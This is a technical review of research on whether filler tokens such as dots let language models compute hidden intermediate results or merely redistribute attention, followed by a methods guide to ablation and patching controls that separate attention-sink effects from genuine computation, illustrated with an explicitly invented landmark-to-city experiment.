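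## Do filler tokens reveal hidden computation or only a shift of attention?

Some language models answer more questions correctly when a row of dots or numbers separates the question from the answer. The row is the same for every question, so the tokens add no information. The model may work out parts of the answer at the extra positions, but those positions also change how heads divide their attention and how far the answer is from the question. Either change could help even if the hidden states at the filler contained nothing about the question. In that case, treating those states as hidden reasoning would be the same mistake as treating an attention sink as part of a circuit.

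### From no benefit to clear gains

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues studied the step-by-step reasoning that models write before an answer, known as a *chain of thought*. To test filler, they replaced this reasoning with dots. *Think Before You Speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports that the dots did not help. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. A commenter on the post argued that filler should only be neutral or harmful, because fixed, meaningless text cannot provide information about any particular task.

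The hidden states of filler tokens can come to depend on the question, even though the tokens themselves do not. Goyal and colleagues describe the possible benefit as extra room for computation. With $K$ tokens in the input, a model computes $K$ vectors per layer before it predicts the next token, and $M$ filler tokens give it $M$ more. But filler does not add layers. A result computed at one filler token in layer 10 can reach other positions only from layer 11 onwards. The model can therefore do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of steps. Written reasoning does allow a longer chain, because the model feeds each word it writes back through all the layers.

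Goyal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters to use filler tokens. They added a *pause token* to the vocabulary, scattered it through the pretraining text, and placed 10 or 50 copies before each answer during fine-tuning. The model beat one trained without pauses on eight of nine tasks. Its score rose by 18 percentage points on a reading comprehension test, but only from 7.5% to 8.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding pauses only during fine-tuning gave smaller gains on about five tasks and hurt performance on GSM8K. A third model, which saw pauses only during pretraining, improved clearly on just two tasks, so most of the benefit came from having pauses in the input when the model answered.

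Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, also found that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. They taught small transformers to use dots, but only when the training included examples of reasoning whose steps the model could carry out in parallel. This fits the idea that filler lets a model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence.

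Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, reported that filler improved accuracy in models not known to have been trained with it. Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer 907 competition mathematics problems immediately, without written reasoning. It solved 45.2% without filler and 51.0% when the prompt counted from 1 to 300 after the problem. Repeated dots gave 50%, and 300 words of placeholder Latin gave 51%.

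Filler helps some models but not others. On generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%. It made no significant difference to GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 or Qwen3-235B, and it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%. Greenblatt also found that stating each competition problem five times helped Opus 4.5 about as much as filler did. Repeats add positions, as filler does, but they also give later tokens more copies of the question to attend to. These experiments measured only accuracy, so they cannot show why either change helped.

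### What each explanation predicts

To separate the two explanations, researchers have to intervene on the filler or look inside it. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Experiment | If the model computes at the filler | If only attention or distance matters |
|---|---|---|
| Put the filler before the question | No gain | A gain is possible |
| Look for intermediate results in the filler's states | They appear | They may appear but have no effect |
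| Insert filler states from another question | The answer moves towards the other question's answer | Little change, or a change in no particular direction |
| Stop the filler from attending to the question | The gain disappears | The gain remains |
| Replace the filler's states with a constant | The gain disappears | The gain remains if the constant draws similar attention |

The first experiment, which moves the filler before the question, is the easiest to run. The causal mask prevents filler in that position from carrying information about the question, but the filler still competes for attention. If it doesn't help there, competition for attention alone is unlikely to explain why filler helps after the question. In models with rotary embeddings, however, the move also restores the original distance between question and answer, so distance could still explain the difference.

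### Gains in two open models

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) ran the first three of these experiments on two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The models saw five worked examples that also contained filler, then had to answer immediately. The table gives accuracy without filler and with an amount that improved it.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
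|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter of an unstated name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | Find 3da − 79 from a list of definitions | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

Kimi K2 received an easier version of the equations, so the two models' results in the last row are not comparable. The equations matter because solving them requires no stored facts. The model has to find the right variable among distracting definitions in the prompt, compute a second variable from it, and then compute the answer.

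Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally on the first task, while scrambled numbers or letters gave scores about 10 points lower. Filler before the question did not help on any of the tasks. On the task of adding two facts, counting turned 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers from wrong to right, but the net gain was small, so it must also have turned many from right to wrong.

Brauer and colleagues then measured attention in DeepSeek V3. Without filler, up to 15.8% of the attention from the position that produces the answer went to the question, with the peak in layer 40. With filler, this fell to 3–4% in the same layer, while 10 dots received 13% and 100 dots received 18%. In the middle layers, 5–12% of the dots' attention went to the question. Information could therefore travel from the question to the dots and from there to the answer. But the same figures show the shift of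 attention that the rival explanation requires, so they do not favour either explanation.

### Intermediate results at the dots

Brauer and colleagues looked for content using the *logit lens*, which converts a hidden state from the middle of the model into vocabulary scores as if it came from the last layer. When the task was to add two facts, the first number was the highest-scoring number mostly at the first few dots, and the second appeared at later dots. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

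Without filler, the intermediate values for the equations all appeared at the answer position. With filler, they appeared across the dots, but in the same order of layers. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The dots therefore seem to spread out the model's usual one-pass calculation rather than replace a written derivation.

The readings are specific to each question. For the equations, Brauer and colleagues added up the scores over all dots in the second half of DeepSeek V3's layers. The hidden middle variable was among the top two numbers in 82.1% of the examples the model solved. In the tasks with facts, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the 50 highest-scoring tokens and asked what the model had been thinking about. For the single fact, with 10 dots, Claude's first guess was right in 84.3% of cases, compared with 0.6% when it saw the list from a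 different question.

None of this shows that the answer depends on what the hidden states at the dots contain, because a hidden state can hold a copy of a number that no later layer uses.

### Transplanting the dots

The transplant experiment tests that dependence. It is a form of activation patching that works on the cache of keys and values. Suppose one prompt asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, and another asks for Elizabeth I's age at death plus 93. The correct answers are 128 and 162. With Mozart as the donor and Elizabeth as the recipient, the experiment has three steps:

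1. Run the model on both prompts, each with 100 dots after the question, and save both caches.
2. Replace the keys and values at the recipient's dots with the donor's in every layer, and leave the rest of the recipient's cache alone, including the question about Elizabeth.
3. Let the model predict the next token, and record how highly it ranks 128 in its whole vocabulary.

Brauer and colleagues did this with 500 pairs of questions that shared the added number but not the fact. The donor's answer moved from rank 96 to rank 11, and in 13% of the pairs it became the model's answer. That share was 22% among pairs where the model had answered the donor's question correctly and the recipient's wrongly.

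An attention sink could hardly produce this result. Both prompts have the same dots in the same places, so the transplant adds no positions and changes no distances. If the dots only absorbed attention, their values would be nearly the same in both runs and exchanging them would change little, as with the do-nothing sinks that Fesser and colleagues tested. The donor's keys might draw somewhat more or less attention than the recipient's, but that would only strengthen or weaken what the model reads from the recipient's prompt. That prompt contains nothing about Mozart, so the change would not favor 128 over 127 or 140.

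Rank is an imperfect measure, though, because a disturbance that makes the model less sure of 162 could raise the rank of many numbers at once, including 128. Tracking the rank of an unrelated number in the same runs would show how much of the change in 128's rank came from this general effect.

The transplant also does not show how much of the calculation had happened at the dots. The dots could hold Mozart's age, or only his name, in which case the answer position would still have to recall the age and add 93. The logit lens results make the first more likely, since the fact itself was among the top two numbers in 84.8% of the examples the model answered correctly.

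For the equations, Brauer and colleagues used 409 pairs that differed in the hidden middle variable but required the same final calculation. The transplant moved the donor's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. It changed the model's answer in 34.7% of pairs, but to the donor's answer in only 6.4% of pairs. More than four in five of the changed answers were some other number, which suggests that the transplant disrupts the calculation as well as carrying specific content.

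### Why so few answers switch

The low rate of full switches has several possible causes. The recipient's question remains visible, and the answer position still gives it some attention. DeepSeek V3 also solves 54% of the single-fact questions without filler, so it can do much of the computation at the answer position. The order of the steps may also matter, because the researchers inserted the donor's states after the model had processed the whole prompt. By then, tokens between the dots and the answer, such as the word "Answer", may have copied information from the recipient's own dots.

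The experiment cannot show whether the dots contribute little to the answer or contribute a lot but are usually outweighed by the recipient's own question. A transplant shows that the answer responds to what the dots hold, but the 18-point gain in accuracy on the single-fact task could still come partly from the shift of attention.

### Twelve positions against forty-one

A further experiment used the sum of two facts to test whether the effect comes from the dots where the logit lens finds each number. With 50 dots, the filler took up 53 positions. Brauer and colleagues labelled a position as holding either number if that number ranked highest there, in at least one layer, in more than 15% of correctly answered examples. They then paired questions that shared one number and differed in the other, and transplanted different groups of positions.

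| Number that differs | Positions transplanted | Places gained by the donor's answer | Full switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | The 12 that hold it | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | The 16 that hold it | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

For the first number, transplanting 12 positions produced 93% of the full effect, while transplanting more than three times as many other positions produced 17%. These percentages total more than 100% because the effects of separate transplants need not add up to the effect of a joint one. If the effect came from general damage caused by mixing two runs, it should have been greater for the larger set of positions.

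The two groups are not fully matched. Donor and recipient should differ most at the 12 positions, so transplanting those probably changes the hidden states more than transplanting the other 41. But a larger change would not by itself make the model answer with the donor's sum, which it did in about 18 of 405 pairs after the 12 were transplanted and in none after the 41 were. This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model can store and use part of a calculation at meaningless tokens, though it comes from one model and a task where filler raised accuracy by only 3 points.

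### A gain that does not need the question

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, studied a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and got results that are harder to interpret. On one task, counting the variables in a short piece of code, 100 tokens of animal names helped the model considerably, but 100 tokens of Fibonacci numbers helped only a little.

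They ran the model with Fibonacci numbers and, one layer at a time, replaced the hidden states at all filler positions with those from the run with animal names. A recovery of 1 means accuracy rose to its level in the run with animal names. Separately, they trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict the correct answer from the average hidden state over the filler. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

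| Layer | Recovery after patching | Classifier, animal names | Classifier, Fibonacci | Classifier, no filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 30 | 1.14 | 67.3% | 54.0% | 53.3% |
| 60 | 0.40 | 65.3% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| 90 | −0.06 | 69.3% | 44.7% | 48.0% |

Baherwani and colleagues found that patching recovered over 90% of the gap at each layer they tested up to layer 30. They conclude that the benefit arises early, but caution that early states may influence later computation without containing the useful result. The first row supports that caution, because at layer 0 the classifier found no information about the answer, yet patching recovered nearly the whole gap. The states there are little more than the embeddings of the filler words, so the patch amounts to replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names in the prompt, which would have to restore the benefit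 whatever its cause.

In the last row (layer 90), by contrast, the classifier did well on the animal names, but patching had almost no effect. By then, the model has presumably already moved whatever information it uses from the filler to later positions, so changing the filler comes too late. The results show that the choice of filler stops mattering somewhere between layers 30 and 70. They cannot show whether the filler holds a partial answer, because the two runs used different kinds of filler with the same question. The transplants in DeepSeek V3 reveal more about what the filler holds because they changed the question and kept the filler the same.

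Baherwani and colleagues tested this more directly by stopping the filler from attending to parts of the prompt during multiplication of two four-digit numbers. The table shows their results for counting tokens with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Text hidden from the filler | No filler | Filler, nothing hidden | Filler, text hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before the filler | 57.3% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
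| Everything before the filler (second test) | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| The question | 42.1% | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| Earlier filler tokens | 42.0% | 50.8% | 48.1% |
| The system prompt | 40.2% | 48.7% | 47.9% |

When the filler cannot attend to anything before it, its hidden states are the same for every question, like those of a BOS token. The total gain from filler then splits into two parts. If $A$ stands for accuracy,

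$$A_{\text{filler}} - A_{\text{none}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{hidden}} - A_{\text{none}})}_{\text{filler with constant content}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{filler}} - A_{\text{hidden}})}_{\text{effect of reading the prompt}}$$

In the first row, constant filler accounts for 3.4 of the 3.6 points gained, and reading the prompt accounts for the other 0.2. In the second row, constant filler did slightly better than filler that could read the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that computation specific to the question cannot explain the benefit in this setting. They suggest that a shift of attention or an effect of position may explain it instead.

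The mask may also have turned the first filler token into a new attention sink, because hiding everything before that token leaves it able to attend only to itself. Kiya and colleagues created attention sinks in the middle of a text under the same condition, including in an earlier Qwen model. The masked filler may therefore have helped by acting as a sink, while the unmasked filler helped in some other way. Measuring attention to the first filler token with and without the mask would test this.

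The smaller differences in the table are not reliable. With 1,000 questions per test, a difference of one or two points can easily be chance. Accuracy without filler was 57% in one test and 40–42% in the others, for unclear reasons, so only comparisons within a row are safe. Accuracy with nothing hidden should be the same in the last four rows, but it ranged from 47.2% to 50.8%. With ten worked examples and random numbers as filler, hiding the system prompt lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 64.2%, which removed nearly all of the gain, but hiding all earlier text, including the system prompt, raised it from 66.4% to 68.4%.

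### Reconciling the two sets of results

The results from DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B do not contradict each other, because they concern different models and tasks. Multiplying four-digit numbers may leave the model little useful work to do at the filler tokens, whereas recalling two facts before adding them splits into parts that can run in parallel. Even within Qwen3-235B, the masking tests used multiplication, while the patching and the classifier used variable counting. No one seems to have blocked the dots from attending to the question in DeepSeek V3 on the equations, where the gain was 30 points. If doing so removed most of that gain, the case for computation at the dots would be much stronger.

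A third explanation is that meaningless tokens help by shifting activations in the model's feed-forward networks. According to Baherwani and colleagues, *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the improvements to these shifts and reproduces them by intervening while the model runs. If adjusting activations directly is enough, the benefit in those cases does not require any calculation at the extra positions. Filler could still hold part of a calculation in other cases, since the transplants in DeepSeek V3 showed specific content at filler positions.

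### Models that reason in vectors

Some models learn to replace written reasoning with hidden states. When a model writes text, it turns its last hidden state into a word and then takes that word as the next input. Coconut, a training method from 2024, skips the word. If $h_k^{(L)}$ is the last-layer hidden state at position $k$, the next input is simply

$$\text{input}_{k+1} = h_k^{(L)}$$

Training gradually replaces written steps with a few of these vectors, called *latent thoughts* or continuous thoughts. Unlike a dot, a latent thought can depend on the question before it enters the first layer. The model does not necessarily use the latent thought's content, and researchers have used the same kinds of intervention to test whether it does.

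In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to reason with five latent thoughts and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Swapping latent thoughts between questions changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points, while swapping written reasoning lowered it by 19 to 50 points. The researchers conclude that latent thoughts are placeholders and that the model does its reasoning elsewhere.

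The comparison with written reasoning is uneven because written reasoning often states the answer, so swapping it can give the model the answer to another question. The latent thoughts also had some effect, since swapping them changed between 8% and 23% of the models' answers. The models had learned to use latent thoughts on logic puzzles, whereas many exam questions mainly test knowledge. The result shows that the models did not need the right thoughts for this exam, but they might need them for other tasks.

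Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, interpret latent thoughts in the opposite way, as compressed reasoning steps, the earliest of which matter most. Their results only modestly support this. Removing all thoughts changed 10.7% of answers, and keeping just the first still changed 8.7%. Transplanting the thoughts from another question changed only 2.5%, compared with 95% for written reasoning. They say the transplant transfers the donor's plan because 48.3% of cases moved in the donor's direction. If that figure is the share of cases in which the donor's answer became more likely, it is no better than chance.

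The researchers also changed 21–24% of answers by pushing an early thought towards the correct answer. This shows that the position can influence the output. But because they supplied the direction themselves, the result does not show what the thought contained before they changed it.

### Pause tokens as a control

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) added the comparison most relevant to filler. They trained versions of GPT-2 small with Coconut and with CODI, another method for latent reasoning. They also trained a control version that followed Coconut's training programme but had learned pause tokens in place of latent thoughts. The inputs at these positions are the same for every question, as with dots. A fourth version used Coconut with its training stages partly mixed up. The table shows accuracy before and after the thoughts or pauses were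 removed.

| Model | Graph puzzles | After removal | Arithmetic | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

On the graph puzzles, where the model has to follow links from one item to another, most versions did not need their latent thoughts. Earlier researchers had seen signs of a search through several paths at once in Coconut's thoughts. Aswal and colleagues found the same signs in the version with pause tokens, which has no latent thoughts. In arithmetic, they could read intermediate results from the pause tokens more often than from CODI's thoughts. Readable intermediate results are therefore weak evidence of how a model reasons, including those the logit lens finds at dots.

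Removing the thoughts badly hurt Coconut's performance on arithmetic. But Coconut's training had ended with thoughts always present, so a prompt without them is unfamiliar as well as less informative. The version with mixed stages improved after removal, probably because its training had continued to include written reasoning, which it could use instead. GPT-2 small reached 41.9% with ordinary written reasoning, close to the 39.1% in the table.

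Patching avoids the problem of the missing positions. Aswal and colleagues ran the model on one question, then on another question with a different answer, and inserted the states from the first run into the second. They measured how closely the output probabilities returned to those of the first run:

$$\text{effect} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}(\text{first run} \,\|\, \text{patched run})}{\text{KL}(\text{first run} \,\|\, \text{second run})}$$

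KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so an effect of 1 means full recovery. On the graph puzzles, patching the thoughts had no effect. In arithmetic, patching all the thoughts together restored the first question's output better than patching the prompt did, at every layer, in both versions of Coconut and in CODI. With pause tokens, this happened only in the later layers. We would expect this if the filler gathers information, because a pause token starts out the same for every question and first has to take in information from the prompt. As with the transplants in DeepSeek V3, the result is specific to the donor's question, so it is hard to attribute to a sink.

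In the version with mixed stages, patching the model's thoughts strongly changed its output, yet the model did better without them. Evidence that filler states influence an answer therefore does not show that they improve accuracy.

### Removing content or removing the position

In a chess model that reasons through latent thoughts, the effect of replacing those thoughts depended heavily on what replaced them. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained Qwen3-14B to choose moves after a series of latent thoughts, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning. The final model chose a legal move in 61% of positions. Replacing its thoughts with the same fixed vector for every board position left this rate unchanged, as did random noise of matching size. Removing the thoughts lowered it slightly, and replacing them with zeros cut it to 9%. Before reinforcement learning, zeros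 had cut the rate from 48% to 1%.

The fixed-vector test shows that the model needs no board-specific information from its thoughts, at least for choosing legal moves. A researcher who tested only zeros would have concluded that the model depends on them. Replacing massive activations with zeros or with their averages produced the same contrast. The chess result does not carry over to the arithmetic models, in which patched thoughts restored the output for a particular question. Latent positions can evidently be placeholders in one trained model and hold part of the calculation in another, so each model and task needs its own test.

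## Which controls separate sink effects from computation?

In an invented experiment, a researcher wants to find where a 32-layer Llama-style model computes which city a landmark is in. The researcher uses 200 prompts of the form "The Eiffel Tower is a famous landmark. It is located in the city of". All the landmark names have the same number of tokens, and the model gives the right city 92% of the time. The researcher then sets the hidden state at one position to zero in layer 12, measures accuracy, and repeats this for every position except the last, where the model produces its answer. Accuracy falls to 3% at position zero, 38% at the full stop and 45% at the last token of the landmark's name. It stays above 85% at the other positions tested.

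The BOS token can't hold information about the landmark because of the causal mask, even though it looks like the most important part of the circuit. The full stop can attend to the landmark's name, so it could hold that information, but it may also be an attention sink. The controls below separate these possibilities, starting with the easiest to run.

### The same first token in every run

The researcher first prints the tokens of every run and checks that each begins with exactly one BOS token. If some runs have a BOS token and others do not, their sinks could be at different positions, and patching between them would mix that difference with the one under study.

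Software often settles this without the researcher noticing. TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing internal states, adds BOS to text prompts by default, even for models trained without it. The comments in its source code, TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), explain that heads often use the first position as a resting place and so lose information from a word that stands there. Adding BOS therefore seems to give better results. The BLOOM models are an exception, with BOS off by default. The default is wrong in these situations:

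- The text is only part of a prompt. A researcher who converts "Eiffel Tower" separately to count its tokens gets one too many, and the patch then lands at the wrong position.
- The model has already processed the first half of the prompt and stored it in the cache. BOS then lands in the middle of the text, where it can become a second sink.
- A chat template has already written BOS into the text, so the prompt gets two.
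- The researcher wants to reproduce a result from a program that does not add BOS.

The setting also applies only to text, so the library adds BOS to a prompt passed as text but not to one that is already tokenized. If the tokenizer has no BOS token, the library uses the end-of-sequence token instead.

In the invented experiment, every prompt already begins with one BOS token, so matching the first token across runs leaves the drop to 3% unchanged. This control can show whether a difference between runs comes from their first tokens, but it can't explain an effect that occurs when all runs begin with the same token.

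### Patches that must have no effect

The next step is to copy a state onto itself, which should reproduce the ordinary output exactly. Any difference comes from the code. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports this check for its patching method. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) edits hidden states by splitting them into components, but skips the splitting when the edit is zero, because rebuilding a state can introduce small numerical changes.

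The researcher then copies the BOS state from the Colosseum prompt into the Eiffel Tower prompt. The two prompts are identical up to "The", so this patch must leave accuracy at 92%. If accuracy changes, the code is wrong or the runs are not aligned. If it stays the same, zeroing the BOS state lowered accuracy by removing a state that is the same for every landmark.

This control cannot show that the model doesn't need the state. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) warns that patching misses anything that varies between pairs of prompts but not within a pair. Suppose the correct answer is a landmark's city in half the pairs and its country in the other half. The word "city" or "country" in the prompt is essential to the answer, but both prompts in a pair contain the same one, so patching it never has an effect.

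### Finding sinks beyond position zero

To find other sinks, the researcher measures three things at every position and layer: the length of the hidden state, the average attention it receives from later tokens, and its similarity to the state at position zero. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, turned the last of these into a detection rule. A token $t$ counts as a sink in layer $l$ if

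$$\frac{h_t^{(l)} \cdot h_0^{(l)}}{\|h_t^{(l)}\|\,\|h_0^{(l)}\|} > 0.95$$

To find this rule, they first looked for tokens with high attention weights. The hidden states of these tokens had norms at least ten times the average and pointed in nearly the same direction as the state at position zero. They then applied the rule to long mathematical reasoning texts in models from 11 families.

Some of the sinks formed in the same early layer as the one at position zero and lasted as long. Others, which Wong and colleagues call *secondary sinks*, formed in the middle layers. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further for reasoning, a feed-forward network in layer 22 turned ordinary-looking tokens into secondary sinks. Secondary sinks lasted between 2 and 22 layers and drew less attention than position zero. They appeared around the depth where attention to position zero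 was weakest, so a researcher who checked only the early layers would miss them.

They occurred almost only in Qwen models and models built on Qwen. In 30 reasoning texts, the rule found 75 in the DeepSeek model, 33,727 in Qwen3-32B and none in Llama-3.1-8B. Further training can also add them. Qwen2-7B had 7, while its mathematical version had 68,709, or more than 2,000 per text. It is doubtful that each of these draws much attention, and the rule does not measure attention.

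The rule also depends on the state at position zero being unusual. Before the massive activation appears, or after the model cancels it, similarity to that state does little to identify sinks. The rule could also miss sinks in models that have few massive activations. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in models that mix ordinary attention with layers that keep only a fixed-size summary of the text. The token with the largest activation often changed from layer to layer, so they chose the sink by the average attention it received from later tokens across all ordinary attention layers, and only then measured its activations.

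In the invented experiment, suppose the full stop meets all three criteria from layer 3 onwards, while the last token of the landmark's name meets none of them.

### Leaving the sinks intact

The researcher can now repeat the experiment without disturbing the sinks. If the intervention covers many positions, as adding noise or steering often does, the researcher skips the sinks. If it covers a single ordinary position, the researcher zeroes that position but restores the sinks' original states in every later layer. If zeroing the end of the landmark's name still lowers accuracy to about 45%, the drop does not come from damage to a sink later in the sequence.

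Wong and colleagues took tokens that would become sinks in layer 22 and, in an earlier layer, replaced their states with the average state of ordinary tokens. This often prevented the sink from forming, and it worked more reliably in later layers. An ablation in layer 15 can therefore prevent a sink from forming several layers later. Comparing the sinks before and after each intervention would reveal this.

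Restoring a sink can also hide real computation. The full stop can attend to the landmark's name, so restoring its original state may bring back the name as well as the sink. If accuracy rose from 45% to 70% after the researcher restored the full stop, either the name or the sink could be the reason. Restoring BOS doesn't carry this risk. The problem is worse in mathematical texts, where many of the secondary sinks Wong and colleagues found were digits. A digit can be part of the answer, although they describe these tokens as semantically uninformative.

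### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The researcher next varies what replaces the state. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) gives a decomposition that shows what each choice removes. It splits an activation $a(x)$ into its average over reference inputs and whatever is specific to the input $x$:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Suppose an activation is $\mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its mean and $\delta(x)$ varies with the input $x$. Zero ablation removes both parts, mean ablation leaves $\mu$, and resample ablation leaves $\mu + \delta(x')$, where $x'$ is another input. If zero ablation does great damage but the other two do none, the model needs the constant part. Sun and colleagues saw this contrast between zero and mean ablation when they replaced the massive activations in Llama 2.

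At a BOS token, $\delta(x)$ is zero for every prompt, so mean and resample ablation replace the state with an identical one and must leave accuracy at 92%. At position zero, these ablations therefore add nothing to the identical-prefix patch. They become informative at the full stop, provided that the average comes from full stops at the same position in other prompts. An average over ordinary words could destroy the sink and cause the same kind of damage as zero ablation.

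The choice of ablation method can determine whether an effect appears. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether a circuit extracted from one band of inputs works better on that band than on others. With resample ablation, the circuits had a small but significant advantage on their own band in every model. The advantage was not significant in any model with mean ablation, and it vanished with zero ablation. Zeroing 71% to 95% of the connections also left models with 410 million parameters or more at under 0.5% accuracy, where differences between circuits are hard to see. The study concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations rather than from specialised circuits.

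Agreement between two ablation methods strengthens a result only if the methods insert different values. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, a 2025 study of grammar in language models, compared zero and mean ablation. Their effects had a correlation of at least 0.988 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but only 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with the high correlations, average activations were around 0.0001 or smaller, so inserting the mean was nearly the same as inserting zero.

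*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an average can also be unlike any state the model normally produces. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists another option, *optimal ablation*, which inserts whichever constant does the least harm to the model's predictions. If the predictions still get worse, they depend on something that varies between inputs.

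### Separating the score path from the value path

Neither the average nor another input's state reveals how a position exerts its effect. For that, the researcher has to change the attention weights and the values separately. Let $a_j$ and $v_j$ be a head's weights and values in the ordinary run, and $a_j'$ and $v_j'$ those after an intervention on position zero. In the layer of the intervention no other value changes, so the change in the head's output is

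$$\Delta\,\text{output} = \underbrace{a_0\,(v_0' - v_0)}_{\text{value path}} + \underbrace{\sum_j (a_j' - a_j)\,v_j'}_{\text{score path}}$$

To isolate the value path, the researcher saves all attention weights from the ordinary run, zeroes the state at position zero, and inserts the saved weights in every later layer. To isolate the score path, the researcher changes only the keys at position zero and keeps the value vectors there unchanged. The table gives invented accuracies for the three positions with the largest effects.

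| Position | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation, attention weights held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 3% | 92% | 91% |
| Full stop | 38% | 74% | 75% |
| End of the landmark's name | 45% | 46% | 47% |

Holding the attention weights fixed removes almost all the damage at BOS, so that damage came from redistributed attention. At the end of the name, neither control makes much difference, as expected if that position held the landmark's identity. At the full stop, substituting a typical full stop removes two thirds of the damage, and the remaining 18 points depend on the particular prompt.

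Holding every weight fixed has a cost, because models also use attention to decide which word to copy. In the task with John and Mary, replacing a name changes where the name movers attend, and fixed weights would suppress that change although it is part of the computation. A narrower version fixes only the weight on the sink and lets the other tokens compete for the rest:

$$\text{output}_i = a_{i0}\,v_0' + (1 - a_{i0})\,\bar v_i'$$

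Here $a_{i0}$ comes from the ordinary run, and $\bar v_i'$ is the new weighted average over the other tokens. This keeps the total attention to the text constant but lets its distribution among the words change.

### Both paths in an image generator

*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* intervenes on both paths in Stable Diffusion 3, where the most attended position differs between heads and between image generation steps. On the score path, the study finds each head's most attended position at every step and subtracts 10,000 from its score before the softmax. In layer 12, this cut the attention to that position from 9.5% to less than 0.001%.

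The table shows the effect on images from 553 prompts. CLIP-T measures how well an image matches its prompt and is normally about 0.33. HPS-v2 predicts which images people prefer. LPIPS measures how different an image looks from the one generated without the intervention, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Positions masked per head | Layers | Change in CLIP-T | Change in HPS-v2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
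| 1 | 12 | −0.0005 | +0.0003 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | +0.0001 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 12 | +0.0011 | −0.0020 | 0.31 |

Masking the sinks changed how the images looked, as measured by LPIPS, but they matched their prompts as well as before, as measured by CLIP-T. With the modified code installed but switched off, 100 images were pixel-identical to the originals, so the masking caused the changes. A researcher using only CLIP-T would have concluded that the sinks do nothing, and one using only LPIPS that they matter a great deal.

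On the value path, the study replaced the sink's value with zeros, the average value, or a mixture of the original and the average. In a test with 32 prompts, none of these replacements detectably changed how well the image matched the prompt. However, the attention figures reported for this test are for position zero, which is almost never the most attended position in this model. The result may therefore not apply to the real sinks, and it remains open whether their values contribute to the look of the image.

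### Matched positions and unrelated donors

Any large enough disturbance can harm a model, so researchers also need to disturb ordinary positions just as strongly. In the image study, masking the most attended position in all heads gave an LPIPS of 0.35, compared with 0.05 for a random position. Both interventions masked the same number of positions, but they removed very different amounts of attention. With more than 4,200 positions in the sequence, a random one receives less than 0.03% of a head's attention on average. The larger effect of masking sinks may therefore be due only to the amount of attention they receive.

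A fairer comparison weakens the sink by just enough to match the ordinary position. Multiplying the exponential of the sink's score by $\eta$ multiplies the weights of all other tokens by

$$M = \frac{1}{1 - (1-\eta)\,a_0}$$

Scaling the sink's contribution by $\eta$ removes as much weight as deleting an ordinary token of weight $a_k$ when $(1-\eta)\,a_0 = a_k$. If the sink has 90% of a head's attention and the ordinary token has 1%, the matching value of $\eta$ is about 0.989. If scaling the sink by this amount has no more effect than deleting the ordinary token, the large effect of removing the sink entirely may only reflect its large weight.

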